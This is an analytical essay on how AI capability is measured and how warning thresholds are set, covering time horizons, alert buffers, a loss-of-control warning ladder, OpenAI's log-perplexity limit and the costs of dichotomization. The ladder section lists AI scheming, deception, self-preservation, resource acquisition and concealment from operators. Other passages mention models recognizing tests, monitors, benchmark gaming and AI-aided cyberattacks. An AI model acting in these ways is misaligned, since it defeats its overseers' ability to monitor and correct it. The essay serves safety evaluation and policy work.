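METR defends using 50% horizons partly on practical grounds. To measure a 99% horizon, it estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero. METR can estimate 80% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that these grew at almost the same rate as 50% horizons.

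That agreement is less reassuring than it may seem, because the same curve produces both numbers. Suppose the model in the invented example goes from 11 successes to 20 on the 16-hour tasks and stays the same on everything else. Its 50% horizon rises from 4 hours to about 6.6. But the new curve is flatter, so the 80% horizon falls from 49 minutes to about 31, even though the model has improved.

For dangerous capabilities, a 50% success threshold may also be too strict, because an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught may need only one success. But retrying helps only on some tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results across runs on the rest.

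### Hours of work and amounts of harm

Even a perfectly measured software horizon doesn't measure danger, because a model with a short horizon may still be very persuasive. METR's note reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see badly. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum post, expresses doubt that all difficulty can be measured in time. For example, it isn't clear how many hours discovering the laws of electromagnetism should count for.

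One response is to keep a separate series for each danger, as AISI does with its time horizon for cyber tasks. This measures the harm more directly but doesn't establish how long a horizon is too long. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. METR notes that a model needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix.

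Both trend metrics and threshold indicators face the problem that no one knows much about which level of capability is dangerous. The writer of a threshold has to commit to a level anyway, while the publisher of a chart can leave that judgment to readers. Supporters of trend metrics regard this as honest, but it means the chart alone can't show whether a model is safe to release.

### When the hard tasks run out

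A trend metric works only while the tests contain tasks that the best models fail. Of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026, only five take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In the invented example, suppose that a much stronger model succeeds in 45, 42 and 38 of its 48 attempts at each of the three task lengths. It passes most of the longest tasks, which take 16 hours, so its curve crosses 50% far beyond them, at about 240 hours. If two more of the 16-hour runs had failed, the estimate would have been about 105 hours. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve because the model wasn't tested on any tasks that long. METR (2026) acknowledges that its results depend more on analytical choices as models near the top of its task suite.

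Gaps in the middle of a suite also cause problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the leading models of 2025 had reached. Since the topics were public, a company could have raised its models' horizon by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. Ten tasks of 167 hours each, with three successful human attempts per task, would take about 5,000 hours, roughly twice the human time in the original study. Long tasks can also quickly become too easy for agents. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people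 weeks.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its measurements, as well as tasks that depend on judgement, where models still had plenty of room to improve. The accompanying post is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models may take longer to master tasks like this, but people have to grade the answers, which makes it harder to repeat the test for every new model.

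## The case for combining the two

A chart of test scores doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a threshold provides no warning before a model reaches it. Several proposals therefore call for tracking a capability over time and tying decisions to particular levels of it or to changes in it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes an if-then commitment that uses two measures. A key risk indicator represents how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must have reached its own. For example, if a model succeeds at a simulated break-in, its developer might have to show that its filters stop 99.9% of requests for that kind of help. Between decisions, the developer can track both indicators to judge whether the safeguards are likely to be ready in time.

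### Alert thresholds and the size of the gap

Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals, so a model could pass one of its Critical Capability Levels between tests. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, the company planned early-warning evaluations with a buffer to allow for this. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the lower cyber level but not the level itself, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

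The buffer has to cover at least the growth between two tests, because a model can just miss the alert and leave a whole interval before anyone looks again. It also needs an allowance for readings that come out too low. For a quantity that grows by doubling, it is easiest to count in doublings:

gap = (time between tests ÷ doubling time) + allowance for noise

In the example with a 32-hour threshold, the time horizon doubles every four months and the developer tests every two, so the first term is half a doubling. With perfect measurements, the developer would set the alert at 22.6 hours. Suppose instead that each reading has a standard error of 0.3 doublings, so about two-thirds of readings fall within a factor of 1.23 of the true value. To be 95% sure that a true horizon of 22.6 hours triggers the alert, the developer must lower the alert by a further 1.64 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5 doublings. This puts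 the alert one full doubling below the threshold, at 16 hours.

This gives the developer at least a 50% chance of a warning by month 8, four months before the true crossing, and at least a 95% chance by month 10. The tradeoff is a 5% chance of an alarm in month 6, when the true horizon is only 11 hours.

Two months is not long to build a safeguard, though. If the work takes six months, the gap must include six more months of growth, or another 1.5 doublings. The alert then drops to 5.7 hours, which the model in the example reaches in month 2. In this example, the time needed to build the safeguard affects the alert level far more than noise does. A developer that sets its alert this low will have to defend an alarm that looks premature.

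The formula also needs a growth rate, so an alert threshold is only as reliable as the tracking of the trend. If the doubling time fell to two months, growth between tests would take up the whole gap between 16 and 32 hours, leaving no room for noise. Google DeepMind's original plan partly dealt with this by scheduling tests by effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The company aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, so faster scaling would bring the next test forward. But a gap calculated from average growth is too small for an ability that appears suddenly, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives sudden appearance as the main reason for having margins.

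### A ladder of warning levels

One alert and one threshold divide the approach into three stages, and a ladder adds more so that the response can grow with the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows its ladder from the intelligence community, where analysts list in advance the signs that would precede an attack and then look for them. The institute wanted a scale that both policymakers and AI researchers could use, because its two tabletop exercises on a loss-of-control incident had shown that the two groups understood the consequences very differently.

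It lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It calls a sign an "indicator" while the sign is theoretical and an "indication" once someone has documented a case. The ladder then grades the indications.

| Level | What people have observed |
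|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indications in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

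A ladder of evidence levels can warn of dangers that have no score. No one can score a model at 40% on scheming, but people can count cases and note where they happened. Several levels also retain more information than a single threshold, and the dates when the evidence reached each level show roughly how fast it is moving up.

However, the definitions don't imply that going from Level 2 to Level 3 is as serious as going from Level 3 to Level 4, so a reader can't extrapolate. The number of incidents also depends on how many people use AI and how many report problems, so it could rise even if the models stayed the same.

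A more specific problem is that the institute doesn't say whether one of Level 4's conditions is enough or all must hold. The table above is based on one being enough. On that reading, a model that strategically conceals its aims in a laboratory test belongs at both Level 1, because the evidence comes only from research, and Level 4, because it involves strategic concealment. The institute cites evidence of AI systems hiding their actions from operators, so such a case is plausible. It also left concrete countermeasures to later publications. Until someone attaches a response to each level, reaching a level doesn't commit anyone to act.

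### A threshold on change: the Sahm rule

Economists have a well-tested example of a threshold on change. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, wanted the government to send people money automatically at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress to agree that there was one. She needed a trigger that was simple and fast and that rarely went off by mistake. Her rule compares recent unemployment with its low point over the past year:

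S(t) = A(t) − min[A(t−1), A(t−2), …, A(t−12)]

Here A(t) is the average unemployment rate over the three months ending in month *t*. The rule signals a recession when S reaches 0.5 percentage points. The monthly rate moves a little by chance because it comes from a survey of households, and averaging reduces this noise.

Applied to the data since 1970, the rule signalled every US recession within months of its start and gave no false alarms before 2024. The committee that officially dates US recessions is much slower. It announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

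In the three months to July 2024, unemployment was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%. The average, 4.13%, was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%. That was enough to trigger the Sahm rule's recession signal, but the economy kept growing through the rest of the year. Sahm said at the time that she did not think the country was in a recession. Unemployment was rising partly because immigration had brought many new job seekers into the labour market, not only because companies were dismissing staff. The measurement was sound, but the cause of the rise was different from the cause behind most of the rule's earlier successes.

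People can use a rule of this kind without deciding which level of unemployment is dangerous, but it can miss a slow rise completely. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, S would settle at 0.48 and never set off the signal, although after four years the rate would be almost two points higher.

AI developers can't copy the formula directly. Unemployment in a healthy economy is roughly flat, so a rise of half a point is unusual. But a time horizon that doubles every few months is always far above its low point for the year, so the signal would always be on. An AI version has to compare the current growth rate with an earlier one, as Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress does. This takes more data, since even one growth rate requires two readings, each with its own noise.

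### A probability computed from several inputs

The designs so far mostly use one kind of evidence at a time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose setting a threshold on a risk estimate that combines many kinds. They object that most companies' cyber thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. Two cases from 2025 are the kind of evidence that should change a risk estimate even if no model's test score has changed. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

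The tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as whether a model really helps attackers, and arrows show which quantities influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence fixes the value of one node, the rules of probability determine the new probabilities for the rest.

A very small network shows the mechanism, again with invented numbers. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives attackers real help. The chance of a severe attack within a year is 5% with that help and 1% without it. Models that give real help pass a benchmark 90% of the time, and other models pass 30% of the time. Testers playing attackers succeed with 80% of the models that give real help and 20% of the others. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the risk of a severe attack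 reaches 3%.

| Evidence so far | Chance of real help | Risk of a severe attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.8% |
| Passes the benchmark | 43% | 2.7% |
| Passes, and the testers succeed | 75% | 4.0% |
| Passes, but the testers fail | 16% | 1.6% |

The benchmark result moves the risk most of the way to the threshold, and the developer can see how close it is. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people know when they are approaching one. The network also gives a principled way to handle two tests that disagree.

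But the output depends on probabilities that people have to guess. If the chance of a severe attack with a helpful model is 3% instead of 5%, the third row falls to 2.5%, and the same test results no longer cross the line. The calculation also assumes that the two tests are independent once we know whether the model is helpful. If both reward the same superficial skill, passing both is little more evidence of helpfulness than passing one. A company that wants to release its model can also dispute several probabilities, whereas a simple threshold gives it only one level to dispute. Publishing the whole network in advance would help because outsiders could see which entry had changed.

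Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it is common enough to provide data for correcting the guesses. They don't offer a definitive threshold. The method would be less reliable for kinds of attack that have rarely happened.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit log-perplexity

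On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and asked the industry to agree on limits based on it. The values are for the models as they come out of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out from training.

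Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, including unintended ones, and that later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning draw them out. If surprising abilities come from pretraining, a measure of pretraining should be the best guide to when to expect them. Benchmarks stop being useful as models improve, as GPT-2-era benchmarks had by the time of GPT-4, but every model can keep getting better at prediction. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

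*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms, so each value converts into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
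| Below 0.80 (2026) | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Unknown |

He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This pairs a risk indicator with a control indicator across a whole industry. He also expects current methods of checking a model's aims to work less well in the 0.68–0.70 range, and models to get better at recognizing tests, so the control indicator may get worse just when the risk indicator shows that more control is needed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named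 no first limit and no date.

### A bend in the line

Two days later METR published an analysis of the same figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that join at a breakpoint. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal OpenAI model out of the fit and discuss what further data would help to interpret the change.

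A developer at 0.76 would need about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. If the industry set its limit at 0.70 and each developer tested a new base model every three months, models would improve by 0.039 between tests at the new rate. The alert would then have to be set at about 0.74, even with no allowance for noise, which is very close to the 0.76 that OpenAI has already reached.

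Thirteen models are few for a fit like this, and the first segment is not very straight. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, roughly as much as the line falls over the whole period before the bend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. The early data therefore looks more like one drop, a long flat stretch and an outlier than slow, steady progress. Something did change in 2026, but the "seven times" figure is relative to an average that few of the early models resemble.

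*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problems, it could quickly use the computing power it had accumulated. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

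If gw is right, the fast rate may not last, and a threshold on the rate of change would have detected a real change with a different cause from the one people feared, as the Sahm rule did in 2024. A limit on the level would be less affected, because a model at 0.70 is equally capable whether its developer got there by catching up or by automating research.

### What the number leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their numbers aren't comparable. Like Fogelson and colleagues, he notes that log-perplexity doesn't directly correspond to a real task. Log-perplexity also misses progress outside pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering it. Finally, nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, since some of the code is unpredictable in principle.

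The margin is hard to set because the floor is unknown. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while the smaller drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. A margin of 0.04 would then cover more capability as models improved, so the danger could grow even as the curve flattened.

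The gap outside pretraining is more serious, because models have already improved that way. Mowshowitz concludes that from 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit of 0.80 would have given no warning during those years, even though METR's time horizon kept doubling. A company that reached an agreed limit could also keep its base model at that level and put its computing power into reinforcement learning.

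Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can change the log-perplexity, or average error per token, even when the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's total error on a file is 270 units. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If a newer tokenizer uses longer pieces and produces 270 tokens, it is 1.00. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, later models would look worse than they are, which could explain some of the flat stretch. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

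Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data, and that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artifact but doesn't rule it out.

Scores seem at least partly comparable between companies. Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. But PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider the companies' scores directly comparable. The test data is a snapshot of OpenAI's code, which may favor models that OpenAI trained on similar code. Mowshowitz would start with something easier, asking every developer to publish how its own models' scores change over time, whether or not outsiders can compare the levels between companies.

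### Nobody predicted which abilities would appear where

The post gives little help in choosing a number for a limit. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. The table above was compiled afterwards, and its last row is blank because nobody has predicted what belongs there.

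Earlier research had suggested that such a record might be possible. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, which is similar for models of different sizes. This supports Pachocki's view that the level matters. But researchers have to find the value for each task by testing models on either side of it, so they can't find it for an ability that no model has yet.

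This undermines the usual way of setting an alert. The formula for the gap works backwards from a known capability threshold, and here the threshold is unknown. A model might reach a limit of 0.70 just before it develops a dangerous ability or long after.

Pachocki can answer that his argument doesn't require a prediction. Earlier falls of this size brought abilities that surprised the people who built the models, so developers should expect the next one to do the same and have their monitoring ready first. That is a good reason to stop somewhere and check, but a weaker reason to stop at 0.70 in particular, since a company that wants to continue to 0.66 could make much the same argument for a later stop. The proposal is more convincing if developers must run a full set of capability tests at the limit, and if their right to continue depends on those results as well as on the monitoring. Pachocki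 wants the limits to rest on "perplexity and other measurements", which leaves room for such tests, but he doesn't name the other measurements.

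## How much information a yes-or-no signal discards

Suppose AI companies agreed on a log-perplexity limit of 0.70, and a developer reported only that its newest model had not reached it. Outsiders could not tell whether the model was at 0.71 or 0.85. Statisticians call this dichotomization, which means cutting a scale at some level and recording only which side a measurement falls on. Most research on its drawbacks comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers often sort measurements into categories. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) cites a survey of 51 studies of people's diets, 50 of which had sorted at least one variable into categories.

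### What a split costs

In *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983), the psychologist Jacob Cohen estimated the effect of splitting one of two related, normally distributed measurements into two groups at its mean. The split made a real relationship harder to detect, by about as much as throwing away 38% of the cases. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) put the loss at about 36%.

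They also gave an example, drawing 50 cases from a simulated population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation in the sample was 0.30, which was statistically significant. It fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant when they split one variable at its median. When they split both, it fell to 0.06, so a researcher who saw only the categories would have found almost no sign of a relationship.

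In a single sample, splitting a variable at a cutoff can raise the measured correlation by chance. When the true correlation was 0.10 and each sample had 50 cases, this happened in 4,126 of 10,000 simulated samples. A developer who finds that a cutoff predicts incidents better than the full score may just have been lucky.

The loss also appears in real data. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing Continuous Predictors in Multiple Regression*, re-analysed a trial in patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. One useful predictor was bilirubin, a pigment in the blood. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, reported that a model using each patient's bilirubin level explained 31% more of the variability in the data than one that used only whether the level was above or below the median.

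A much larger comparison, presented in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), points the same way. It covers 21,435 randomized medical trials, about two-thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had more participants on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but less precise results and fewer significant findings. This is weaker evidence than the bilirubin example, because the two groups of trials studied different things, and a trial that counts deaths has no underlying measurement to use instead. But in many of the trials, researchers had created the yes-or-no outcome by splitting a measurement at a threshold, so they could have avoided the loss.

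### Thresholds that are still far away

A yes-or-no signal discards the least information when its threshold is in the middle of the range of values, but a warning threshold usually starts far above the current value. The amount of information lost then depends on the distance between the two.

Suppose a test gives readings that are normally distributed around a true value μ with standard deviation σ, and the indicator switches to yes when a reading is above a level *L*. Let

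c = (L − μ) / σ

so that *c* is the number of standard deviations from the true value up to the threshold. The chance of a yes is 1 − Φ(c), where Φ(c) is the share of the normal curve that lies below *c*. If μ rises slightly, this chance rises at a rate of φ(c)/σ, where φ(c) is the height of the curve at *c*.

Fisher information is a standard measure of how much a result reveals about an unknown quantity such as μ. For a yes-or-no result, it equals the square of that rate divided by the variance of the result, which is Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)). A full reading has Fisher information of 1/σ². Dividing the first by the second gives

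share of information kept = φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

When the threshold is at the true value, φ(0) is 0.399, and the share of information kept is 0.399² ÷ 0.25, or about 64%. MacCallum and colleagues reach the same figure using correlations. Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang (2009) show in *Consequences of Dichotomization* that the loss for normal data is at least 36%. The loss grows quickly as the threshold moves away from the true value.

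| Standard deviations to the threshold | Chance of a yes | Information kept | Yes-or-no results needed to equal one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | 69 |

When the threshold is three standard deviations from the mean, almost every result is a no, and the same would be true if the threshold were four away. A yes would be very informative, but it would happen only about once in 740 tests.

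In the example of a time horizon that doubles every four months, the threshold was 32 hours and each reading had a standard error of 0.3 doublings. With the time horizon measured in doublings, the formula gives these shares.

| Month | True horizon (hours) | Standard errors to the threshold | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.3 | 5 | less than 0.001% |
| 8 | 16 | 3.3 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 22.6 | 1.7 | 22% |
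| 12 | 32 | 0 | 64% |

For the first eight months, the developer learns almost nothing from the yes-or-no signal about how far its model is below 32 hours. Most of the signal's information comes in the last four months, when work on a safeguard that takes six months to build should already be under way.

If a developer makes its test more precise but still publishes only yes or no, outsiders learn less. Halving the standard error would give each full reading four times as much information, but the yes-or-no result in month 10 would keep only 0.6% of it, compared with 22% of the original amount. With the noisier test, an occasional reading above 32 hours was a sign that the true horizon was close, and the more precise test almost never produces such a reading.

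### Adding a few more levels

A few extra levels recover most of the loss. Cox (1957) posed the general problem of condensing measurements into a small number of groups while keeping as much information as possible. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, solved a version of it for converting electrical signals to digital form. For a normally distributed signal, he calculated where to put the cuts and how much squared error remains. Subtracting that error from one gives the share of information kept, on the same scale as the formula above.

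| Groups | Cut points | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% |
| 6 | 5 | 94% |

Adding a second cut point recovers almost half of the information lost with a single one, while adding a fifth recovers only about two percentage points more. Altman and Royston likewise consider the loss quite small with four or five groups.

How much information is lost depends on the distribution of the data. Gelman and Park's *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (2008) examined a simple method that compares the top quarter or third of cases with the bottom quarter or third and ignores the middle. For normally distributed data, this method was 81% as efficient as using the full numbers, compared with 63% for a split down the middle. For two distributions with more extreme values, its efficiency was 69% and 74%, while that of the two-way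 split fell to about half. Gelman and Park recommend adding the three-way comparison to the full analysis, mainly to explain results to a general audience.

These figures also assume that the thresholds are close to the quantity's current value. In the time-horizon example, levels at 32, 64 and 128 hours would be no more useful in month 6 than a single threshold at 32. Levels at 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours would be much more useful. Even in the worst case, where the true horizon is halfway between two levels on the logarithmic scale, as at 11.3 hours, the developer would keep about 41% of the information. Warning levels therefore need to cover the whole range leading up to the dangerous level, including some that the model will reach soon and that may not seem dangerous.

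### How pass/fail scoring can create a jump

Reducing results to pass or fail can also change the apparent shape of progress. Suppose a model passes a task only if it gets all 10 steps right, and each step has the same independent chance of success. The pass rate is then that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Pass rate for all 10 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
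| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 0.60 to 0.70 has improved, but an evaluator who runs 20 attempts will probably see no passes either time. A later rise from 0.80 to 0.95 moves the pass rate from 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden new ability.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to respond to claims of emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual gains. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Ability seemed to appear abruptly with size when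 they counted only completely correct answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The paper also showed that a suitably harsh score can make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly. This is strong evidence that scoring can create jumps, but it doesn't prove that every jump comes from scoring.

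Some jumps do seem to remain under continuous scores, including the pretraining-loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found on certain tasks. *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that combines gradual change with real differences between models. The researchers trained many copies of small models, varying only their random starting points. On some artificial tasks, copies of the same size fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. The proportion in each group changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see an abrupt jump.

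Two natural groups like these would be a good reason to use two categories, because the cut would fall in a gap with few cases to misclassify. Psychology researchers sometimes defend categories in a similar way, by claiming that people come in distinct types. MacCallum and colleagues reply that researchers have to test for such groups rather than assume them, and the same applies to AI abilities.

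Right-or-wrong scoring also makes progress harder to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* As models grow, the probability they give to the right answer may rise predictably. But whether they get the question right also depends on how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong options, which changes much less regularly with size. Each step in converting the probabilities to a right-or-wrong mark therefore weakens the link between model size and score.

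A measure based on length can reveal progress that success rates hide. If the success rate per step is *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake is

n = log 0.5 / log p

This gives about 3 steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.80, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Its experiments also show a problem with the simple formula, which assumes that steps are independent. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes.

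In 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. If the steps were all equally hard and independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 98% per step. A model with a 90% rate per step would finish the attack only about 3% of the time and would most likely fail all ten attempts. Steady improvement could therefore have produced the apparent leap in 2026, although real steps differ in difficulty and ten attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

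The completion rate is still a valid measure of danger. An intruder who gets through 28 of 32 steps may not reach the data they wanted, so the harm could rise as suddenly as the completion rate does. The number of steps completed is more useful for anticipating that rise. An evaluator who records both can judge how dangerous a model is now and how close the next one may be to completing every step.

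### Signals and regressions for currency crises

Economists have compared the two kinds of warning directly. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) looked for early signs that a country's currency would collapse or that its central bank would spend its reserves defending the currency. They followed 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and foreign reserves, in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. An indicator sent a signal when it passed a cutoff, and the signal counted as correct if a crisis came within 24 months.

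Each cutoff was a percentile of the country's own history, so a country with volatile exports needed a bigger fall to trigger a signal. The percentile for each indicator was chosen to give the fewest false signals relative to correct ones, and it often flagged roughly the most extreme tenth of months. For a normally distributed predictor, a cut at the tenth percentile is 1.28 standard deviations from the mean and keeps only about 34% of the information.

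Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Predicting Currency Crises*, tested whether the discarded values would have helped. They used probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to estimate the chance of a crisis in the next 24 months. They entered the indicators as yes-or-no signals, as percentiles, and in a flexible form that let the risk both rise gradually and jump at the cutoff.

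The flexible form tests the main assumption behind the signals. If a threshold captures everything important, the risk should jump at the threshold and be flat on either side. Berg and Pattillo found that the risk generally rose with the indicator, so values below the cutoff also contained useful warnings. Their regression on the underlying values forecast crises better than the signals did, including in a test on the 1997 Asian crises, which had not been used to tune either method. Both methods did better than guessing but were still unreliable.

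The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of dichotomization, because the regression also weighs all the indicators together, while the original method chooses each cutoff separately. Searching for the best cutoffs also handicaps the original method. Altman and Royston warn against ever choosing whichever cutoff gives the most convincing result, because doing so exaggerates the difference between the two groups. A cutoff that fits past crises unusually well will probably do worse on the next one. AI developers who set a threshold by looking back at which models caused trouble would face the same problem, with far fewer cases than 20 countries provide.

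### When the loss does no harm

No information is lost if the developer publishes the score alongside the yes-or-no signal. Doctors call a patient "hypertensive" and still write down the blood pressure. Altman and Royston accept that such labels help in treating patients, but they object to researchers who discard the measurement before analysing the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, likewise accepts that decisions require categories but not that statistical analysis does. Developers can also do this in their safety policies, using a threshold to decide on safeguards and publishing the score for everyone else.

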